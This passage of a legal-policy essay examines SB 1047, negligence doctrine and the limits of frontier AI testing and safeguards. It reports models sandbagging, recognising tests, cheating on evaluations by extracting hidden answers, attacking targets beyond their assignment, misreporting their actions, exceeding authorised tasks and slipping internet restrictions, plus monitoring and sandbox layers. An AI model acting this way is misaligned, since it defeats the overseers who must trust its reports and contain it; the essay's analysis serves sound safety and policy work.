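Lofgren had concluded that the legislature should set the bill aside. Anthropic instead proposed keeping a duty but postponing most of the judgment about whether a developer had met it. Developers would have to design, publish and implement their own protocols. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to do this, made materially false statements about its protocol, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

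A court would probably know more after a disaster than before one. Instead of having to imagine how a model might contribute, it could trace how the model did, and ask whether an available test would have revealed that route or an available safeguard would have blocked it. The drawback is that this evidence comes only after people have died. Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay, because bankruptcy limits the company's losses but not the victims'. Anthropic also had an interest of its own, since it would have been among the companies the state could sue.

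The legislature accepted part of the proposal. It dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, made the quality of the protocol relevant to reasonable care, and limited the main civil penalty to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to Brookings, the resulting bill let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, which Brookings thought made it much less protective.

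That description goes too far. The final text let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, for any violation, even if it had caused no harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a developer that published no protocol at all. Under the April text, the court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but could impose the civil penalty without either. So the amendments removed early fines and allowed early injunctions. An order against releasing a model is surely the remedy that most needs good science, because a judge would have to decide in advance that the risk was unreasonable.

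Anthropic (2024) raised this in a second letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It told Newsom on 21 August that the power to seek injunctions was narrower than the earlier enforcement scheme but "still a vector for overreach". It also worried that auditors, who would have to check compliance with the whole bill, might end up judging reasonable care before any harm. Nevertheless, it now believed, though it was not certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It cited the youth of the field as a reason both to avoid prescriptive rules and to make companies invest in the science of reducing risk. It suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

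### What negligence law asks

Negligence law requires people to act as a prudent person in their position would, given what they know or should know at the time. Liability has never required certainty about the danger, and a defendant can be negligent even if everyone else in the business behaved the same way.

The classic authority on that point is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when the barges sank in a storm. Radio weather forecasts would have warned the crews to seek shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that an entire trade might have been too slow to adopt "new and available devices", and that the courts had the final say on what care required.

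This means an AI developer could not defend weak testing merely by pointing out that its competitors tested just as weakly. But the ruling concerned an "available" precaution. Hand noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and nobody doubted that a crew that heard the forecast could act on it. The case therefore supports liability for ignoring a precaution that works, but gives less guidance about one whose value nobody can estimate.

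Hand later set out how to weigh a precaution, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it would have been less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For an additional precaution, the relevant probability is how much it would reduce the chance of harm.

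Suppose extra testing of a model costs $1 million and might prevent $500 million in harm, SB 1047's damage threshold for critical harm. The developer must do the testing if it would cut the chance of that harm by more than 0.2 percentage points ($1 million divided by $500 million).

Now suppose that the experts' estimates of that cut run from 0.001 to 1 percentage point. On the lowest estimate, the testing is worth 0.00001 × $500 million, or $5,000, and the developer may skip it. On the highest, it is worth 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, and skipping it is negligent. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether the developer must test. Averaging the two extremes doesn't settle it either, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 0.5 points, which makes the testing worth $2.5 million, so skipping it is negligent. The geometric average, which statisticians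 often prefer when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, is about 0.03 points, which makes the testing worth roughly $158,000, so the developer may skip it.

This is the best version of the argument from immature science, because the corrections that the bill's supporters made do not refute it. Someone making it can accept that SB 1047 did not demand certainty, let developers choose their methods and judged them by the knowledge of the time. They can still object that applying even this modest standard requires a rough idea of how much good a precaution would do, and that estimates for some precautions vary too widely, by as much as a thousandfold, to provide one. How much the estimates actually vary depends on how well anyone can measure the risk.

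The difficulty also depends on how much the precaution costs. In the example, all the experts would have to agree that the developer owed a test costing less than $5,000 and did not owe one costing more than $5 million. If the possible harm were $50 billion instead, the same estimates would value the testing at between $500,000 and $500 million, and almost all of them would justify the $1 million test. The formula would then fail mainly for much more expensive precautions, such as delaying a release for months or abandoning it, which the final text of SB 1047 could have required.

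### Replies from the common law

A lawyer would object that courts do not really calculate with the formula, and Hand agreed. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that of the three quantities only the cost of the precaution could ever be estimated numerically, and often not even that. Juries decide whether drivers, surgeons and manufacturers behaved reasonably without being given probabilities, and negligence law has long managed with such rough judgments.

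Negligence law also provides that the party bringing the claim loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under SB 1047 that party would normally have been the state. If the Attorney General could not persuade a court that a prudent developer would have run the extra tests, the developer would not have been liable for omitting them. The move from reasonable assurance to reasonable care made its largest difference here. Poor science counted against the developer under reasonable assurance, because a protocol had to provide confidence that the science might be unable to supply, but it counts mostly in the developer's favour under reasonable care. This makes the duty possible to meet but also weak, particularly where precautions are expensive and their benefits unclear.

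A developer cannot avoid responsibility by choosing to stay ignorant. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), an asbestos case brought by a sick worker, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products with effort proportionate to the danger. Under that principle, an AI developer that failed to look for a catastrophic capability would be easier to condemn than one that tested honestly but misread the results.

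Supporters of the bill added that developers already owed reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee reminded legislators that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The code contains no exception for new technologies. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell and colleagues relied on this duty, and Brookings concluded that SB 1047 largely clarified what it meant for frontier models. Courts have also required care from the makers of other technologies that were still immature. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held a car maker responsible for a wheel whose defect a reasonable inspection would have revealed, half a century before Congress provided for federal car safety standards. Colorado had also enacted a duty of reasonable care in May 2024, although it covered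 discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophe.

If AI safety science were too immature for courts to apply SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, they also could not decide an ordinary negligence claim against an AI developer after a disaster. Few of the bill's opponents seem to have believed that, and the veto did not affect such claims.

Still, the existing duty was less settled than the bill's supporters implied. Courts are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer for a crime that a stranger commits with its product. Anthropic agreed that a laptop's maker should not be liable if a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, but it thought AI was different because developers can in principle train a model to refuse destructive tasks. But Anthropic also described the bill as "strengthening and clarifying" tort law, so even by its account the bill would have added something. And an ordinary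 negligence claim for damages requires an injury, so it is no precedent for an injunction against a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Hindsight, juries and open models

Knowing that a disaster happened also distorts people's judgments of care. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), an experiment about a city deciding whether to take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of the participants who made the decision beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. A majority of those who were told that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions designed to counteract the effect made no significant difference.

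The bias occurs in other fields too, but it has more influence where the science is immature. An auditor accused of missing a fraud can show the jury a professional standard written before anyone knew of the fraud, whereas a frontier developer in 2024 could show mainly its own protocol and those of a few rivals. If experts' estimates had differed by a factor of a thousand before the catastrophe, the victims' lawyers would naturally call the expert with the highest estimate. SB 1047's four considerations would have helped a little by directing attention to the developer's conduct, but the bill did not specify how much weight a court should give each one.

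Under *The T.J. Hooper*, industry custom does not settle what reasonable care requires, so copying competitors would not have been a complete defence. This eases Chilson's worry that developers would simply copy one another, since each would have had some reason to do better than its competitors. But it also adds to the uncertainty, because a developer could not have known in advance that matching its competitors was enough. A legislature could offer certainty by making compliance with a particular standard a full defence, but it would need a standard good enough to justify doing so.

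Developers that publish their weights face the greatest legal risk, because they cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. According to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well conclude that releasing a dangerous model with open weights was unreasonable. Lofgren feared that companies would withhold models from California. In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she cited Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal systems in Europe. The example shows that companies do withhold products for legal reasons, but she attributed Meta's decision to Europe's precautionary rules, not to a duty of care.

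Russell and colleagues replied that liability can make a release no longer worthwhile only if the developer itself believes the risk of catastrophe is too high. This would be true if courts made no mistakes and developers received all the benefits of their models. But a developer may think its model is safe and still fear that a jury will disagree in hindsight. It also bears the legal risk itself while collecting only a fraction of what a freely available model is worth to the researchers and companies that use it. It may therefore hold back a model whose benefits to the public exceed its dangers.

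It is unclear how much of this caution SB 1047 would have caused. As Brookings observed, the bill's effect on open models depended on how far its standard went beyond tort law's existing standard, and no court had yet decided what that existing standard was.

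## What tests of frontier models can and cannot establish

Whether a developer took reasonable care depends partly on what it could have learned from its tests. In 2024 Lofgren doubted that developers could confirm that a model was able to cause a critical harm. By late 2026 they could do so for some harms, most clearly in cybersecurity. They still could not show that a model was unable to cause a given harm or would never cause it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was therefore still partly right that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science.

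One convincing demonstration proves that a model has a capability, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have phrased the task badly, allowed too little time or withheld a tool that a real attacker would have. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of a summit of governments, warns that testers' failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. A different team might have found something, because the outcome of red teaming depends on who is in the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use.

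### How much a clean record proves

Sometimes the question is how often a model misbehaves, and statistics can then say how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that a model fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, and that testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. At the usual confidence level of 95 percent, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

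(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean trials show that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. A tester needs about three million clean trials to show that it is below one in a million.

Such low failure rates matter because so many people use these models. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each made one request a week, a failure rate of one in a million would produce 700 failures a week, and a rate of 0.3 percent would produce 2.1 million. Most would be harmless, but a developer worried about catastrophe has to care about the rare harmful one.

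A computer can feasibly run three million short trials, but it is much harder to make them independent and to draw them from the conditions the model will meet in use. A tester may learn little more from three million small variations on one question than from the first few. Attackers also search for wording that works rather than choosing requests at random. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A tester who had tried a million requests in the present tense would have recorded a very low failure rate and missed this weakness.

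Models can also behave differently in ordinary use than in tests without anyone trying to misuse them. Bengio and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues call this mismatch between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". They conclude more generally that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets.

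### The biology trial

Testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes to test whether a model would help someone make one. Many have relied on written questions about virology and laboratory methods, on which the best models outperform experts. But someone who can get a good answer from a chatbot may still be unable to do the laboratory work it describes.

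In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

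The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). Taken alone, this result looks like good evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices no useful help.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people in either group succeeded. They had planned it on the assumption that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

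More detailed measures showed some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

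The trial also shows the difficulty of elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Participants had four hours of training in using chatbots. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A more skilled user might have got much more from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

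Even so, the trial was a proper experiment on one of the dangers that SB 1047 named, and it corrected an impression that written benchmarks had given. Its estimate for a typical task varies by a factor of three and a half, far less than the thousandfold disagreement in the negligence example above. But the negligence formula requires the change in the chance of an attack, which also depends on how many people would try and whether they could obtain the materials. The trial covered neither. It was also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, when developers had already released newer models.

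### Models that recognise a test

A test of how a model tends to behave is useful only if the model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment that casts doubt on whether models do. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be being tested, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

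Many models can now recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the records of 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. Their main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

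The researchers asked the models directly, so they regard these scores as an upper limit on what the models would detect unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The methods for measuring this ability are themselves immature. A poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

The evidence is mixed on how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), on how models' own values bias their answers, researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The measured bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed direction in Gemini 3.1 Pro. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that remarked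 on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Telling a model that it is being tested may have a stronger effect than the model's own suspicion. A tester who does not know which result applies to a new model cannot safely assume that it would behave as well outside the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

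Researchers have made some progress in testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave this way, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside testers often lack.

A positive finding about capability is weakened much less if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. But recognizing the test could make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

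### Faulty benchmarks and METR's three answers

Other tests give wrong results because their designers or users made mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, tests whether a model can fix problems from real software projects by running automatic checks on its solutions. Developers adopted it widely, and OpenAI regarded progress in such skills as important to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce original human solutions,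 because the problems came from public software that many developers use for training.

A test can overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised the solutions, or understate it if the checks on its answers are faulty. Faulty checks are the greater worry in a safety test because they can hide a dangerous ability.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the success rate of frontier models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, found about 30 percent of the tasks to be flawed, and withdrew its recommendation. If that share holds for the public tasks, a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would have scored only about 70 percent, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the flawed tasks. Some may have done so by cheating. According to The Decoder's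 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Cheating caused even more trouble when METR (2026), a research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

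The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Besides the cheating, the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR had said in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

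METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the most serious threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a reasonable expert judgment, but a developer could not have used the time horizon to prove it in court.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Because the model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents, METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies as well. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release cannot settle the matter, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

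### What tests have found in cybersecurity

Tests have produced their clearest positive findings in cybersecurity, because testers can have a model carry out a simulated attack and check whether it worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs such tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In September 2026 it reported on tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. It used supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

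These figures show that the models could carry out the attack in the simulation. They are poor estimates of how often either model would do it in real use, where it would have other instructions, might face active defenders and would probably have its filters on. The comparison between the models is more informative, provided both were tested under the same conditions.

Developers already make formal decisions based on such evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. The framework's 2025 version defined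 the level to include a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

OpenAI set the threshold and judged its own model against it, so outsiders have reason to want the evidence checked. But a developer that reports a dangerous capability invites restrictions on its own product, which makes the report more credible than a claim that the product is harmless. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside the laboratory. By this point, it was no longer tenable to claim that nobody could confirm a dangerous capability for cyberattacks.

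The evidence on biological weapons is less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The companies did not need to prove the danger before acting, though they could not say how large it was.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. This criticism of model testing would apply even if the tests were flawless. Their main example is phishing. A fraudulent email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link, so its text looks like any other office email. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To ensure that its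 model never writes phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

They make the same point about biological weapons. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern ordinary biology, and the hardest steps take place in the physical world. They write that testers should not expect to learn whether someone can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". Engineers in other fields have traditionally taken context into account. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

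If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no test of a model can show whether it meets a statute's requirement that it be safe. But their argument is weaker against a statute that regulates models by what they can do. The danger a car poses depends on the driver and the road, but its top speed can be measured without knowing either. Similarly, a tester can find out whether a model with specified tools can take over a specified network without knowing who will use the model.

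In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, posting under his first name, accepts part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. He holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes skill. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to deliberate misuse.

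Later evidence gives each side some support. Hong and colleagues' trial supports the warning that answering questions about biology is very different from making a virus. However, AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive in the laboratory, which Narayanan and Kapoor had listed among the hard steps. Their essay also predates models that can carry out long cyberattacks themselves. When a model scans a network, finds a flaw and exploits it, a tester can see most of the harmful work. Whether those actions are harmful still depends on context, since they are legitimate if the network's owner has hired someone to test its defences.

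Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare defences. They doubt that developers will look hard enough for dangers, because a developer that finds one it cannot prevent must then admit to releasing a dangerous product. That is an argument for outside testers, and perhaps also for making the search compulsory.

### Duties that present tests could support

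The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is good enough to justify requiring developers to look for particular dangers. A law could require a developer to test before release whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to make a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance, and to record how it did so. The record should include what tools and how much time the model had, how the testers handled cheating, and whether the model seemed to recognise the test. The law should require the method as well as the score because any one of METR's three estimates would have misled readers on its own.

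Naming a benchmark in the statute would be a mistake. SWE-bench Verified lasted about eighteen months before OpenAI abandoned it, and its recommended successor was soon abandoned too. Legislatures rarely amend laws that quickly, so an agency or the developer would need the power to replace a test that had stopped working.

Once a developer has seen its model carry out a serious attack in a simulation, the state can reasonably impose stronger duties on the developer to report the finding, restrict access to the model and explain what protection it has put in place. The developer might object that the simulation was too easy, but the result is concrete and others could try to repeat it.

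Duties that apply when a developer "cannot rule out" a capability are harder to draft. Companies have already added safeguards on that basis, so the approach is workable. But no finite set of tests can exclude every route to a harm, so under a literal reading of the phrase, the law would soon cover every frontier model. Legislators would have to specify how close a model must come to the capability before the duty applies, for instance by completing most stages of a simulated attack.

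Present tests cannot support a duty to certify that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or a legal limit such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The spring version of SB 1047 came too close to imposing such a duty by requiring developers to reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. The final version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under that ban, the state could have used a test that found a dangerous capability against a developer that released the model without safeguards, but a developer could not have cleared its model by showing that tests found no such capability. If a developer had found the danger and added safeguards, the case would have depended on whether those safeguards worked.

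## What can be shown about safeguards

The House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 wrote that methods for mitigating the risks of AI were in their infancy. That could mean that no safeguards exist, that existing ones do not reduce harm, or that developers cannot demonstrate their effect to anyone outside the company. Safeguards existed in 2024, since every leading chatbot refused some dangerous requests. The harm they prevented is harder to measure, because a refused user may turn to another model and nobody records the attacks that did not happen. Even a developer with good evidence may be unable to share it, since people could learn how to beat its filter from a record of the attacks that succeeded.

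A developer can adopt a safeguard with only good reason to think it helps, but a court enforcing a safety duty needs a demonstration that it does. How close developers can come to demonstrating this depends on whether the safeguard is meant to stop people from misusing a model or to make the model itself behave safely.

### Safeguards against misuse

To prevent misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model writes back, limit who can use the model, and protect its weights from theft. Testers evaluate refusals and filters by attacking them and counting the harmful requests that get through. Better tests also count the harmless requests the safeguards block, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

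Wrongly blocked requests matter because dangerous ones are rare. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, a filter that stops 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests would probably come from biologists or security engineers doing their jobs. A law based only on the 99 percent figure would encourage developers to tighten the filter until those people could not use the model.

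Testers can also measure how much effort an attack takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about forty times as long, for the second. But they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

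OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. It based this on its own tests and on attacks by outside testers. Such a comparison can help a developer choose between training methods, but a court cannot determine from it whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a model that is much harder to misuse than its predecessor may still be too easy to misuse.

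Restricted access is easier to verify than a refusal rate, because an inspector can check the list of approved users. It also prevents people without access from trying to jailbreak the model. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But such a restriction works only while the weights stay secret, so publishing them ends it. A developer can hire people to try to steal the weights, but their failure is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service with more time and money would also fail.

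### Training a model to behave

Misuse filters help less when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, such as hiding what it has done or taking unauthorised actions. Developers try to prevent this through alignment training, which aims to make a model act as people intend. They measure the result by comparing how often the model misbehaves in tests before and after training.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI agents can now do some of this work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They tested their ideas on small open models, training for about 30 minutes on a single chip each time,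 and built on whatever scored well.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score of 1 the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The score for each failure was the geometric mean across its three to five benchmarks, or zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

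The leading methods reduced all ten failures on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured the agents. The 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

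A smaller experiment more closely resembled how a frontier developer works. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the model that Anthropic released. Sonnet had been working to raise the score on this same kind of audit, so the 65 percent is probably somewhat too favorable.

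The study is good evidence that training can reduce failures that researchers already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about other failures, because the agents need a benchmark to work against. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting a method to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

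OpenAI found the next month that good behaviour in one model does not guarantee it in the next. On 28 September 2026 it abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, and that it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, she described both problems as regressions from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing less than four weeks earlier.

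This episode supports both sides. OpenAI's tests revealed the problem and the company acted on them, so a duty to test a model and hold it back if it fails is workable. But OpenAI's training had made the newer model more deceptive, which suggests that the method is not mature. The company also set the standard and judged the model itself, as it did with its cyber rating of Astra. Since customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work, the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that was otherwise an excellent product.

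In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company therefore combines alignment training with monitoring and with sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. If three such layers each fail to stop a dangerous action one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same weakness defeats all of them, they fail together one time in ten. A shared weakness is a real worry because a model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at deceiving its monitors. To claim the lower figure, a developer would have to show both how often each layer fails and that the layers fail independently.

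### Safety cases

A safety case organises evidence of this kind into an argument that others can criticise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

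Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot contact the internet during a training run. As evidence, it offers network records showing no open connection and 3,000 failed attempts by its strongest existing models to get out. The developer argues that a message would have to leave the sandbox and then cross the barrier around the computing cluster, that the attempts tested both obstacles, and that the new model is not much more capable than the models that made them. By the rule of three, 3,000 failures put the success rate below about 0.1 percent, but some doubt remains because that limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, and the new model may become more capable as training continues.

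Setting the case out like this lets a reviewer see which assumption matters most. Here it is the comparison between the old models and the new one, so the reviewer might ask the developer to repeat the test halfway through training. OpenAI had such a failure in September 2026, when one of its agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models.

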